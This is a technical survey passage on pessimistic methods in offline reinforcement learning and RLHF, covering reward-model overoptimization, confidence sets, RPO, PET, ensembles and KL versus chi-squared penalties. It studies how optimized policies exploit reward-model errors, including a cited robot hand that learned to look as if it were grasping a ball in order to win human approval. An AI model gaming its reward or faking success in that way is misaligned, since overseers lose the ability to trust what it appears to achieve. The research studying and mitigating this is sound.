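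This criterion does not penalize a rule for missing a good option that the data barely cover. That is reasonable if the data probably contain good behavior, as hospital records might, but less reasonable if the data come from a poor policy.

### Good policies from the wrong rewards

The ATAC results with reversed rewards, mentioned earlier, come from a much larger experiment. *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning* set the true rewards to zero, replaced them with random numbers between 0 and 1, or flipped their sign. The researchers trained about 16,000 agents on simulated robot tasks, using ATAC, PSPI, CQL, IQL and the decision transformer, which predicts actions from a desired return.

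ATAC often kept a robot upright longer with the wrong rewards than with the right ones. The table gives average episode lengths, out of a maximum of 1,000 steps.

| Dataset | Behavior policy | True rewards | Zero | Random | Negated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, random | 22 | 79 | 714 | 553 | 959 |
| Hopper, medium | 457 | 808 | 1,000 | 999 | 998 |
| Walker2d, medium | 840 | 977 | 1,000 | 998 | 1,000 |

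Part of the effect on Hopper's random data comes from a change to the dataset. In the data with wrong rewards, the researchers had removed the transitions in which the robot falls. When they also removed these transitions from the data with true rewards, the average episode length rose from 79 to 567.

The rest of the explanation is that a pessimistic learner avoids situations that are missing from the data. Suppose every step gives a reward of −1 and γ is 0.99, so standing forever is worth −100. The ATAC code allows values as low as twice the worst possible return, which is −200 here. If states outside the data get that value, leaving the data after ten steps is worth about −190, so the robot does better by staying within the data. Episodes of Hopper and Walker2d end when the robot falls, so the long runs in the data are mostly good ones. A policy that stays within the data for a long time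 therefore has to keep the robot upright.

The paper proves that sufficiently pessimistic versions of several algorithms, including ATAC, PSPI, VI-LCB and MOPO, learn policies that approximately maximize the given reward while staying within the data. If all such policies also have a high true return, the learned policy is nearly optimal even when the given reward is wrong. The theorem assumes that the data cover the optimal policy.

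In HalfCheetah, every episode lasts 1,000 steps, so no run can do better by lasting longer. The CQL scores below show how much the effect depends on the algorithm and the data.

| Dataset | True rewards | Zero | Random | Negated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, medium | 85.0 | 55.0 | 36.9 | 89.0 |
| Walker2d, medium | 81.4 | 2.0 | 1.2 | 14.5 |
| HalfCheetah, random | 30.7 | 1.0 | −1.4 | −5.4 |
| HalfCheetah, medium | 57.2 | 43.2 | 43.5 | 42.7 |
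| HalfCheetah, medium-expert | 75.2 | 81.2 | 69.6 | 42.4 |

CQL with wrong rewards did about as well as imitation on HalfCheetah's medium data. All the algorithms generally needed better rewards on the medium-replay data for Hopper and Walker2d, where many different behaviors keep the robot upright.

In tasks with a goal, the data can also favor success. On 15 robot-arm tasks, the researchers ended each run when the arm succeeded and marked that state as final. Failed runs stopped after 500 steps without a final state, so a pessimistic learner treated what came next as unknown. ATAC and PSPI, trained with wrong rewards, usually matched or beat behavioral cloning. The original tasks don't signal an end on success, and the paper notes that data from them would generally lack this bias.

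These results are no argument against pessimism, since pessimism keeps the policy within the data. But they do make a high benchmark score weaker evidence that an algorithm is good at maximizing rewards. The researchers recommend also training each algorithm with wrong rewards, to measure how much of its score comes from the data alone. However, they tuned up to four settings for each dataset and type of reward by testing policies in the simulator with the true rewards, which someone who had only the wrong rewards could not have done.

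The same tendency can help with safety. In 16 navigation tasks, the researchers deleted every transition that incurred a safety cost and ran ATAC on the rest. It stayed within the cost limit on nine tasks, compared with seven for the best specialized method on each task. But if a dataset reflects a harmful practice, pessimism also pushes the learned policy toward that practice, and relabeling the rewards may not correct this.

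### Averaging over plausible models

A Bayesian learner maximizes its average return over the environments that are plausible given the data, instead of preparing for the worst one. *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (Ni, Derman and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the difference with a two-armed bandit. Arm 0 gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.5, and the dataset contains only pulls of that arm. After training, the policy makes 100 choices.

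A sufficiently pessimistic policy always takes arm 0 and earns 50 on average. Suppose arm 1 gives a reward with probability 0.2 or 0.8, and both are equally plausible. A policy with memory can try arm 1 ten times, keep taking it if it gives a reward at least five times, and otherwise return to arm 0.

| Arm 1's true probability | Always arm 0 | Try arm 1, then choose |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 50 | 46.1 |
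| 0.8 | 50 | 79.8 |
| Average | 50 | 63.0 |

The memory is essential, because a policy that ignored its results and always took arm 1 would also average 50 over the two cases. In Ni and colleagues' own version, the Bayesian agent trained on an ensemble of reward models and likewise lost a little when arm 1 was worse and gained a lot when it was better.

The dataset is still fixed during training, but this policy explores during deployment. Trying an unknown arm ten times does little harm in a game but could be unacceptable in a hospital. Ni and colleagues suggest adding an uncertainty penalty where safety is critical.

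NEUBAY, an algorithm for larger problems, trains 100 models of the environment and treats them as equally plausible. Each simulated run uses a single model from start to finish, and a recurrent network gives the policy a memory of the run so far. NEUBAY does not penalize uncertainty. It stops a simulated run when the models' predictions differ more than they do anywhere in the recorded data, and the critic then estimates the remaining return.

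These runs are much longer than the 2 or 5 steps that RAMBO simulates. In 21 of the 23 tasks with episodes of up to 1,000 steps, the 75th percentile of their length was between 64 and 512 steps. Long runs reduce overestimation because the critic's final estimate is discounted more. With γ = 0.99, an estimate that is 100 too high adds 95 to a target after 5 steps, 53 after 64 and 0.6 after 512. Long runs also accumulate more model error, which NEUBAY limits with its stopping rule and with layer normalization inside the models. When Ni and colleagues lowered the stopping threshold from the maximum recorded disagreement to the 90th percentile, the average score on D4RL's walking and running tasks fell from 80.1 to 22.5, and the critics' estimates were far too high.

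The NEUBAY paper tests its method on 33 datasets from the D4RL and NeoRL benchmarks. The last column of the table gives the best average among the conservative methods compared. For the robot hand and the mazes, that comparison includes only model-based methods.

| Tasks (datasets) | NEUBAY | Best conservative method |
|---|---|---|
| Walking and running, D4RL (12) | 80.1 | 83.6 |
| Walking and running, NeoRL (9) | 64.7 | 73.3 |
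| Robot hand (6) | 21.1 | 28.1 |
| Ant mazes (6) | 28.8 | 64.9 |

NEUBAY had the highest mean score on seven datasets, and its lead was statistically significant on three of them. Its largest gains were on two robot-hand datasets and on Walker2d's random and medium datasets. It raised the best score from 27.9 to 34.1 on the random Walker2d data and from 95.5 to 106.4 on the medium data.

NEUBAY's performance depended on the type of data more than the overall averages show. It was among the best methods on 5 of 11 low-quality datasets and 5 of 7 medium-quality datasets with moderate coverage, but on only 3 of 15 medium-quality datasets with narrow coverage. On Hopper's medium data, for example, it scored 54.2, while the best conservative method scored 110.8.

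Adding an uncertainty penalty to NEUBAY raised that Hopper score to 105.8, but no single penalty worked on every task. On D4RL's walking and running tasks, penalty weights of 0.04 and 0.2 hardly changed the average score, and a weight of 5 lowered it to 57.4. In the four mazes where NEUBAY had succeeded at all, even the smallest penalty lowered the average from 43.2 to 5.0.

It is less clear how much NEUBAY gains from adapting during use, as the bandit policy does. Removing its memory lowered its average score from 80.1 to 75.8 on D4RL's walking and running tasks but raised it from 64.7 to 66.8 on NeoRL's. Ni and colleagues also tuned two settings for each dataset in the true environment, as many competing papers did.

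### Sampling models while staying near the data

*Offline Policy Optimization with Posterior Sampling* (Lin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) takes a related approach. Its algorithm, PSPO, trains ten models and draws from them to simulate transitions. It gives each model a weight proportional to exp(−βF), where F is the mean squared difference between the critic's values and the Bellman targets the model predicts. The weights change as the critic and policy change.

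F measures agreement with the critic, not accuracy. Suppose the critic values an action at 10, model X gives a target of 10 and model Y gives 8. With β = 1 and only this action to compare, X gets about 98% of the weight. If the true value is 8, the weighting favors the model that has the same error as the critic. On HalfCheetah, PSPO's weights were often so concentrated that it effectively used only one or two of its ten models.

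Lin and colleagues prove that alternating updates to the weights and the policy converge under conditions that include limits on β and on how much the models disagree. Convergence does not imply a high return in the true environment. In their experiments, the models consistently predicted higher returns than the policy achieved, so PSPO does not produce lower bounds on the actual return. Actual performance still improved almost steadily during training.

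PSPO averaged 91.2 on 18 walking and running datasets, compared with 88.2 for the strongest competitor, Guo and colleagues' method, which samples pessimistically from possible dynamics. PSPO had the highest score on 13 of the 18 datasets but on none of the three random ones. On the 12 datasets on which both PSPO and NEUBAY were tested, PSPO averaged 84.0 and NEUBAY 80.1.

Lin and colleagues describe PSPO as free of pessimism, but it penalizes the policy for departing from the behavior policy. Removing that penalty lowered the score on every dataset, by 5% to 79%. The results suggest that a penalty on model uncertainty is unnecessary if something else keeps the policy near the data.

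### The symmetry of the penalty

These comparisons all test a policy in the environment that produced its data. In *Generalization in offline RL*, Weltevrede, Spaan and Böhmer (2026) study new environments. Lyu and colleagues had argued that milder pessimism helps a network generalize to unseen actions. Weltevrede and colleagues argue that for new environments, whether the penalty respects the problem's symmetries matters more.

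Their example is the Rotational Reacher, a simulated two-joint arm whose shoulder sits somewhere on a circle. The hand has to reach the circle's center, so rotating the whole scene does not change which joint movements are best. Training uses four shoulder positions 90° apart, and testing uses others.

Their first theorem covers an infinitely wide network that learns from a given table of pessimistic values, without any bootstrapping. It makes the following assumptions:

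- The training states are those an optimal policy visits in the training environments.
- The true values are the same under every rotation (or other symmetry), and the pessimistic values are the same under the rotations seen in training.
- An optimal action has the highest pessimistic value in every training state, by a large enough margin.

The theorem states that the policy is then optimal in the test environments with high probability, however large the penalty. A second theorem states that a much milder penalty can fail if it breaks the symmetry.

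In a small example from the proof, the agent starts on a circle and has three actions. Action 1 ends the run with a reward of 1, while actions 2 and 3 do nothing. With γ = 0.9, the three actions have true values of 1, 0.9 and 0.9 everywhere. Suppose the training values include a penalty of 1 that varies with the starting position.

| Position | Action 1 | Action 2 | Action 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 1 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
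| 90° | 1 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| 180° | 1 | −0.1 | −0.1 |
| 270° | 1 | 0.9 | −0.1 |

Action 1 is best at every training position, but the values of actions 2 and 3 move around a circle as the position changes. A network that continues this pattern at 45° gives action 3 a value of about 1.11. The agent then chooses action 3 forever and earns nothing, even though every training value was pessimistic.

However, the published proof wrongly assumes that a pessimistic value can't be larger in magnitude than the true value. For example, −100 is below 1 but has a much larger magnitude. The bound on the network's error grows with the magnitude of the training values, so the proof does not establish the result for arbitrarily large penalties. The second theorem relies on the same step.

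Weltevrede and colleagues ran experiments that do not depend on the proof. They trained ordinary networks on the Rotational Reacher with symmetric and asymmetric penalties, using 50 random seeds. The best possible return is about 1.

| Largest penalty | Symmetric, training positions | Symmetric, new positions | Asymmetric, training positions | Asymmetric, new positions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.98 | 0.76 | 0.98 | 0.76 |
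| 0.1 | 1.00 | 0.92 | 1.00 | 0.73 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.68 |
| 10 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.51 | 0.23 |

The middle two rows are the clearest evidence, because both versions still perform perfectly at the training positions. With a penalty of 10, the asymmetric version fails even at those positions. The symmetric penalty also had an advantage that a real offline algorithm lacks. It penalized every action except the one an already trained agent preferred, which made the best action easier to identify.

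In a second experiment, Weltevrede and colleagues trained IQL itself on ten recorded runs from a single position. They compared two ways of teaching it the 90° rotations. One adds rotated copies to the training data. The other trains on the original data alone but penalizes the policy network when its outputs differ between original and rotated inputs. The table shows average returns at new positions.

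| Data | No rotations | Rotated copies | Penalty for different outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | 0.49 | 0.94 | 0.98 |
| Half expert, half noisy | 0.34 | 0.68 | 0.96 |
| Noisy | 0.32 | 0.61 | 0.85 |

CQL gave similar results. These methods make the policy symmetric without changing how pessimistic the algorithm is, so they support the broader point about symmetry more directly than the claim about penalties. They also require knowing the symmetry in advance, and Weltevrede and colleagues tested them only on this one task.

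## Pessimism about learned reward models

The methods so far start from recorded rewards. Developers training a language model to write better answers usually have no rewards to record, so they train a reward model on people's judgments and then optimize the language model against it. This is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The prompt is the state, the response is the action, and the language model is the policy. Each episode has only one decision, so there is no bootstrapping, and any overestimate comes from the reward model.

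### Fitting a reward to comparisons

People find it easier to compare two responses than to score one, so the dataset consists of prompts, pairs of responses and a record of which response someone preferred. The Bradley–Terry model links these choices to a reward r:

probability that a beats b = 1 / ( 1 + exp( −(r(a) − r(b)) ) ).

A response whose reward is 1 higher than the other's is chosen 73% of the time, and one whose reward is 3 higher is chosen 95% of the time. The reward model is usually a language model that outputs a single number. Maximum likelihood estimation trains it to make the recorded choices as likely as possible. Only differences in reward matter, because adding 10 to the reward of every response doesn't change any of the probabilities.

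Developers then optimize against the learned reward in two main ways. Reinforcement learning, often with the PPO algorithm, changes the language model's weights to raise the reward of its responses. Best-of-n sampling draws n responses and keeps the one with the highest learned reward, without changing the weights.

### Overoptimization

Both methods can raise the learned reward so far that the true quality of the responses falls, which is called overoptimization. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured this effect on models from the GPT-3 family. Human judgments were too expensive, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. They labeled 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the response with the higher gold score as the better one. They then trained smaller "proxy" reward models on these labels, optimized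 a language model against each proxy and tracked the gold score.

The gold score rose at first and then fell, while the proxy score kept rising. Two formulas fit the gain in gold score:

- best-of-n: d(α − βd)
- reinforcement learning: d(α − β log d)

Here α and β are fitted constants, and d is the square root of the KL divergence between the optimized policy and the initial one, which measures how far apart they are. Under these formulas, the gain from best-of-n falls to zero at twice the distance of the peak, and the gain from reinforcement learning at about 2.7 times. For best-of-n, the KL divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n, which grows very slowly with n, so if the peak came at n = 150, the gain would not disappear until n reached about 26 million. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using values of n up to 1,000, and it correctly predicted the results up to 60,000.

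Larger proxies and more comparisons both improved gold scores. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance. A language model with 6 billion parameters gained less from optimization than one with 1.2 billion, but its gold score peaked at almost the same distance.

Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to responses unlike those in the training data. For example, if longer answers are always better in the data, the proxy may give a high score to an absurdly long one. They reach this conclusion because random noise in the proxy would not explain the fall. Suppose the proxy equals the gold score plus independent noise, both follow normal distributions centered on zero, and their variances are equal. A response with a proxy score of 3 then has an expected gold score of 1.5, and one with a proxy score of 6 has an expected gold score of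 3. The gold score rises only half as much as the proxy score, but it still rises.

Overoptimization also occurs in methods such as direct preference optimization (DPO), which train the language model directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the overoptimization formula for reinforcement learning also fits results from these methods, with GPT-4's judgments in place of the gold score.

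### A poorly covered response can win by chance

In the bandit with 101 arms, a poor arm could win because its only sample happened to be good. The same problem can arise with comparisons. *Iterative Data Smoothing* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2024) gives an example in which one response has a true reward of 1 and two others have a true reward of 0. The data compare the good response with the first poor one 1,000 times and with the second only once.

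The second poor response has a 27% chance of winning its single comparison. If it wins, maximum likelihood makes its reward infinitely higher than the good response's, because any finite difference would leave some probability of the poor response losing. A policy that maximizes the learned reward then always gives this poor response. With ten such responses, each compared once with the good one, the chance that at least one wins rises to 96%.

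Iterative data smoothing gradually replaces the recorded choices with the reward model's own predicted probabilities during training. The model still learns from comparisons that appear often in the data, but a single surprising result has little effect.

### Pessimistic maximum likelihood

The same researchers had already applied a confidence interval to this problem. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, assume that the reward is θ·φ(s, a), where φ is a known vector of d features, such as the last hidden layer of a language model, and θ is a vector of unknown weights. Let x be the difference between the feature vectors of two compared responses, and let Σ be the average of xxᵀ over the n comparisons. They prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the maximum likelihood estimate θ̂ satisfies

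√( (θ̂ − θ)ᵀ (Σ + λI) (θ̂ − θ) ) ≤ w, where w = constant × √( (d + log(1/δ))/(γ²n) + λB² ).

Here B limits the size of the weights and λ is a small positive number. All the weight vectors that satisfy this inequality form a confidence set, which plays the role of the version space. The algorithm scores each policy by its lowest average reward over the set. If φ̄ is the average feature vector of the policy's responses and v is a fixed reference vector, this score is

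θ̂·(φ̄ − v) − w √( (φ̄ − v)ᵀ (Σ + λI)⁻¹ (φ̄ − v) ).

The penalty has the same form as PEVI's, but it applies to the policy's average features instead of to each action separately. The loss against any comparator policy is at most a constant times the comparator's penalty. When the data cover the comparator well, this bound is of order √(d/n), and no algorithm can improve on that rate in the worst case.

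The penalty uses a reference vector v because comparisons reveal only differences between responses. For example, comparing responses with features (1, 1) and (1, 0) never reveals the first weight, but that weight doesn't affect which response is better. The penalty could be arbitrarily large without v, but setting v to one response's features limits the other's penalty to at most w.

The constant γ can make the bound very loose. If the rewards of two responses can differ by up to D, the proof gives 1/γ = 2 + exp(D) + exp(−D). This is about 4 when D is close to 0 and 150 when D is 5, so achieving the same bound requires about 1,400 times as much data. When one response is far better, people almost always choose it, so their choices give little information about how much better it is.

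Zhu and colleagues also prove that the plain estimate can fail no matter how many comparisons there are. In their example, each response has two relevant features, with true weights of −1 and 0.1. With 1,000 comparisons, for instance, 999 are between responses 1 and 2, and one is between responses 2 and 3.

| Response | Features | True reward | Number of comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 1) | −0.9 | 999 |
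| 2 | (1, 0) | −1 | 1,000 |
| 3 | (0, 0) | 0 | 1 |
| 4 | (0, 1) | 0.1 | 0 |

Response 2 has a 27% chance of beating response 3. If it wins, the estimate of the first weight is positive, and the greedy policy chooses response 1 or 2, which loses at least 1 in reward. More comparisons between responses 1 and 2 can't correct the estimate, because both have the same first feature.

The pessimistic rule avoids the mistake with high probability. A valid lower bound for response 1 or 2 cannot exceed its true reward, which is negative. If v is zero, the lower bound for response 3 is exactly 0, so the rule loses at most 0.1. With enough data, it chooses response 4, even though no comparison included it. Response 4 differs from response 3 exactly as response 1 differs from response 2, so the 999 comparisons also determine its advantage over response 3.

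Two later papers adapt the idea. *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback* (2025) uses a lower confidence bound instead of the estimated reward in best-of-n sampling, and proves that the loss shrinks with the inverse square root of the number of comparisons. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) shows that, for linear rewards, its regularization term is equivalent to using the worst reward in a confidence set.

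These results assume fixed features, but developers usually train the whole reward network. For nonlinear rewards, Zhu and colleagues' bound includes an error term that doesn't shrink with more data, and they leave open whether a better bound exists. They also note that the algorithm may not be directly usable with neural networks.

### An adversarial reward that becomes a supervised loss

Liu, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF*, replace the confidence set with a penalty, much as ATAC does for value functions. For each policy π, they choose the reward r that minimizes

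η × ( average reward of π − average reward of a baseline policy − β × KL divergence of π from the reference policy ) + L(r),

where L(r) is the Bradley–Terry loss on the comparisons. The algorithm selects the policy with the highest resulting score.

This looks hard to compute, but it reduces to a short formula:

1. Swap the order, so that the policy responds to the reward. Liu and colleagues prove that this leads to the same policy under certain conditions, which hold if the class of rewards is compact and convex.
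2. For a fixed reward r, the best policy has a known form. Its probability for each response is the reference policy's probability times exp(r/β), divided by a constant Z that makes the probabilities sum to 1.
3. Solve this for the reward: r = β log(policy's probability / reference policy's probability) + β log Z.
4. Substitute this into the objective. Log Z cancels everywhere. The loss L becomes the DPO loss, and the other terms become −ηβ times the average log-probability of the baseline's responses, plus a constant.

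That last term is the standard supervised loss for imitating the baseline. If the baseline is the distribution of preferred responses in the dataset, the algorithm is DPO plus supervised training on those responses. Liu and colleagues call it regularized preference optimization (RPO).

Their smallest example shows why the extra term helps. Responses a, b and c have true rewards of 1, 0.5 and 0, and the data contain one comparison, in which a beats b. The DPO loss is lowest when b has zero probability, however the rest is divided between a and c. A policy that gives a half the time and c the other half therefore minimizes the loss. The supervised term raises the probability of a, which leaves none for c.

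If the class of reward models contains the true reward and the data cover the comparator, the loss after N comparisons is at most of order 1/√N, with a constant that grows exponentially with the range of rewards. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 5, there are only 400 candidate reward models, the coverage coefficient is 1, and the chance of failure is 5%. The largest possible loss is then 5, and the main term of the bound falls below it only after about 270 million comparisons.

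Liu and colleagues tested RPO on two language models with about 7 billion parameters. During DPO training, the probability of the preferred responses fell steadily, and RPO reduced this fall. GPT-4 preferred RPO's answers to DPO's in 56% of cases for one model and 54% for the other. With 150 prompts for each model, neither figure is clearly different from 50%. RPO also scored higher on two chat benchmarks for both models, mostly by small margins.

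RPO relies on a baseline policy that the data cover. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) proposes a pessimistic version of DPO that does not require knowing the data distribution.

### PET: making the reward model itself pessimistic

RPO still limits the policy's KL divergence from the reference policy. Xu, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF*, put all the pessimism into the reward model instead, so that any optimizer can then use it without a limit. Their method, PET, fine-tunes an ordinary reward model as follows:

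1. For each prompt in a batch, draw n responses from the base language model and keep the one with the highest learned reward.
2. Draw one response from the reference policy.
3. Change the reward model to lower the first response's reward relative to the second's, while continuing to fit the human comparisons.

Unlike ATAC, PET does not need to train a second network, because best-of-n sampling with the current reward model is already the best response among all best-of-n policies.

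The theorem compares the best-of-n policy under PET's ideal reward model with any other best-of-n policy that the data cover. It makes the same main assumptions as Liu and colleagues' theorem, including that the class contains the true reward, and its bound differs only in lacking a KL divergence term. But the proof has a gap, because it assumes that the final reward model is also the worst one for the final policy, which the theorem's conditions do not guarantee. The theorem also doesn't cover policies trained with PPO.

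Xu and colleagues tested PET on summarizing Reddit posts, using models with 1 billion parameters. Another language model judged whether each summary was better than one written by a person. With best-of-n sampling, PET raised the win rate from 32.0% to 39.2% at n = 64, and from 34.2% to 36.8% at n = 128. The ordinary reward model did no worse as n increased from 16 to 128, so this test shows that PET's reward model was better but doesn't show overoptimization, for which PPO was a harder test.

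| Reward model | Win rate with KL penalty | KL divergence | Win rate without penalty | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 40.2% | 9.2 | 7.2% | 192.6 |
| PET | 36.0% | 11.6 | 40.8% | 114.0 |

Without a KL penalty, the ordinary reward model led to a very poor policy, while PET's led to a good one that was far from the reference policy. This is strong evidence that PET removed most of the errors PPO would have exploited. The evidence that PET beats the usual approach is much weaker, since PPO with an ordinary reward model and a KL penalty did almost as well. In direct comparisons, the judge preferred PET with PPO to that approach 57% of the time but was almost evenly split between PET and DPO.

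RPO's win rate was 34.0% and DPO's was 38.8%, whereas RPO did better than DPO in Liu and colleagues' experiments. A second task was to write positive movie reviews. The judge for this task had also supplied the training labels, so its score was the true reward. PET averaged 96.1 over two runs and DPO 95.0, but PET's results varied by more than that difference.

### Ensembles of reward models

Another approach is to train several reward models and penalize responses on which they disagree, as SAC-N and EDAC do with critics. Coste and colleagues compared three ways of combining the rewards in 2023: the mean, the minimum, and the mean minus a multiple of the variance. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, show that all three are special cases or approximations of one formula:

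−β log( average of exp(−Rᵢ/β) ),

where Rᵢ is the reward from model i. The formula gives the worst expected reward when an adversary can shift weight toward the pessimistic models but pays a cost for doing so. A very large β gives the mean, and a β close to zero gives the minimum. If the rewards follow a normal distribution, the result is exactly the mean minus the variance divided by 2β.

Suppose eight of ten models give a response a reward of 2 and the other two give it −1. The mean is 1.4.

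| β | Exact formula | Mean minus variance/(2β) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.32 | 1.32 |
| 1 | 0.43 | 0.60 |
| 0.25 | −0.60 | −1.80 |

With β = 0.25, the variance rule gives a lower reward than any of the ten models. The variance is also hard to estimate from a few models: with five, the typical error is about 71%. Hahami and colleagues still recommend the variance rule for small ensembles, because the exact formula is sensitive to a single low reward. They derive these results without running experiments.

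They also show that the penalty comes from assuming an adversary, not from uncertainty alone. A standard Bayesian treatment of the same problem gives the same formula with the signs reversed, which raises the reward of uncertain responses.

Coste and colleagues reported that the pessimistic rules reduced overoptimization. Eisenstein and colleagues, also in 2023, found that ensembles helped with both best-of-n sampling and reinforcement learning but did not eliminate overoptimization, because the models can share the same errors. If every reward model has learned that longer answers are better, they will all give a rambling answer a high reward, and neither taking the minimum nor penalizing variance will lower it much. Eisenstein and colleagues also found that the minimum could do worse than the mean when the ensemble was small or its members were too similar.

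### Errors that more comparisons do not fix

The guarantees for pessimistic maximum likelihood, RPO and PET all assume that some reward in the class matches what people want. They protect against choosing the wrong reward from too little data, but not against a class in which every reward is wrong.

Suppose the reward model is linear in answer length and has no other inputs. People give a 100-word answer a true reward of 0, a 200-word answer 1 and an 800-word answer −2, but the data compare only answers of 100 and 200 words. The estimated slope approaches 1 per 100 words, so the model gives the 800-word answer a reward of 7 relative to the 100-word one. As the data grow, the confidence interval around the slope shrinks to zero width and the lower bound on that reward also approaches 7, so the pessimistic penalty vanishes even though the estimate is wrong. Coverage doesn't reveal the error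 either, because in a linear model the rewards of the shorter answers determine the reward of the longer one.

Liu, Shi and Sun (2024) acknowledge in *Dual Active Learning for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that the estimated reward can be systematically biased if the features cannot express people's preferences. Their method selects which responses to compare and which annotators to ask, then learns a pessimistic policy from the answers. They also drop the assumption that all annotators are equally reliable. When the rewards of two responses differ by 1, one annotator might choose the better response 73% of the time and another 95%, so the second annotator's choices should count for more.

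Gao and colleagues' experiments probably contain both kinds of error. With the number of comparisons fixed at 90,000, larger reward models withstood more optimization, which suggests the smaller ones could not represent the gold reward well enough.

In those experiments, the gold score is the true objective by construction, but real annotators can prefer a response that only appears to be what they want. Gao and colleagues cite a robot hand that learned from human feedback to look as if it were grasping a ball. A reward model that predicted those judgments perfectly would still give the fake grasp a high score, and a confidence interval around its predictions would not reveal the mistake.

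## Limiting how far a language model moves from its reference policy

PET makes the reward model itself pessimistic. A more common safeguard leaves the reward model unchanged and penalizes the language model for moving away from the reference policy, the model that optimization starts from. A reward model is usually fairly accurate on responses that the reference policy often writes, so a policy that stays close to it has fewer errors to exploit. How much this protects depends on how the penalty measures distance.

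### The KL penalty

For a given prompt, let π(y) and π_ref(y) be the probabilities that the optimized model and the reference policy give to response y. The usual objective is

average of r(y) − β log( π(y)/π_ref(y) ),

where the average is over responses from π. The average of the logarithm is the KL divergence. As in the derivation of RPO, the best policy gives each response a probability proportional to π_ref(y) exp( r(y)/β ). DPO's loss comes from the same formula, so DPO has this KL penalty built in.

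The exponential in the formula can make the KL penalty too weak. Suppose the reference policy gives a worthless response once in 10,000 times, and the reward model wrongly assigns it a reward of 1 and every other response 0. With β = 0.1, the best policy under the objective gives the worthless response 69% of the time. The penalty for this policy is only 0.57, less than the 0.69 it gains in learned reward. Even a policy that always gave the worthless response would have a penalty of just 0.92, because the KL divergence depends on the logarithm of the probability ratio.

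*Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) argues that a KL penalty does not mitigate heavy-tailed reward errors, where extreme values are rare but not negligible. For example, suppose a response has a probability of one in a trillion under the reference policy but an erroneous reward of 1,000. A policy that produces this response 1% of the time raises the average learned reward by about 10, with a KL divergence of only 0.22.

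### Chi-squared divergence and coverage

The chi-squared divergence averages the probability ratio itself instead of its logarithm:

χ² = average of π(y)/π_ref(y) over responses from π, minus 1.

CQL's penalty sums to the same chi-squared divergence. With β = 0.1, the chi-squared penalty for the policy that gives the worthless response 69% of the time would be about 473. The best policy under this penalty gives that response only 0.06% of the time.

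Penalties with equal coefficients are not necessarily equally strong, however. A KL penalty with β = 0.56 also reduces the probability of the worthless response to 0.06%, but it makes the policy too cautious on other prompts. The last column of the table shows this for a prompt where the reference policy gives two responses equally often and the reward model correctly rates one of them 1 higher.

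| Penalty | Probability of the rare, worthless response | Probability of the common, better response |
|---|---|---|
| KL, β = 0.1 | 69% | over 99.9% |
| KL, β = 0.56 | 0.06% | 86% |
| Chi-squared, β = 0.1 | 0.06% | 100% |

The average ratio, 1 + χ², is a coverage coefficient, denoted C(π). If the reward model's root mean square error on responses from the reference policy is ε, then its average error on responses from π is at most ε√C(π), by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. In the example, ε is 0.01 and the policy that gives the worthless response 69% of the time has a coefficient of about 4,730, so the bound is 0.69. This is exactly the amount by which the reward model overrates the policy.

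Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, build their guarantee on this inequality. In a simplified version, let π̂ be the policy with the highest learned reward minus βC(π), and let c be any comparator policy. Then

J(c) − J(π̂) ≤ ε√C(c) + βC(c) + ( ε√C(π̂) − βC(π̂) ).

The expression in brackets is at most ε²/(4β), however poorly the reference policy covers π̂. Setting β to ε/(2√C(c)) makes the whole loss at most 2ε√C(c), which depends only on the comparator's coverage. A KL penalty cannot cancel the error in the same way, because the KL divergence is at most log C(π), while the error can grow with the square root of C(π).

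This argument does not depend on why the reward model is wrong, so the penalty, unlike a confidence interval around the reward, can help with errors that more comparisons would not fix, provided those errors are small on average under the reference policy. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) proves a related bound that starts from the correlation between the learned and true rewards under the reference policy. If the correlation is 0.8, χ² is 1 and the learned reward has risen by one standard deviation, the true reward has risen by at least half a standard deviation. If χ² is 4, the same rise in learned reward no longer guarantees any improvement in the true reward.

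### χPO: a one-line change to DPO

Huang, Zhan and colleagues turn the chi-squared penalty into a training method called χPO. It replaces the β log z in DPO's loss with β(z + log z), where z is the ratio π(y)/π_ref(y). The added z comes from the chi-squared penalty. The logarithm stays because a chi-squared penalty alone can set some probabilities to exactly zero, and the reward can then no longer be written in terms of the policy. χPO also clips the difference in implied reward between two responses to at most twice the largest possible reward. In the example with the worthless response, the best policy under χPO's combined penalty gives that response about 0.09% of the time when β is 0.1.

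With n comparisons and rewards between 0 and R, χPO's loss against a comparator c is, with high probability, at most

constant × V e^(2R) √( C(c) log(|Π|/δ) / n ),

if β suits that comparator. Here |Π| is the number of candidate policies and δ is the allowed probability of failure. The theorem makes these assumptions:

- People's choices follow the Bradley–Terry model, and both responses in each comparison come from the reference policy.
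- The policy class contains the best policy for the true reward under χPO's combined penalty.
- Within the policy class, the implied rewards of two responses to the same prompt differ by at most V.

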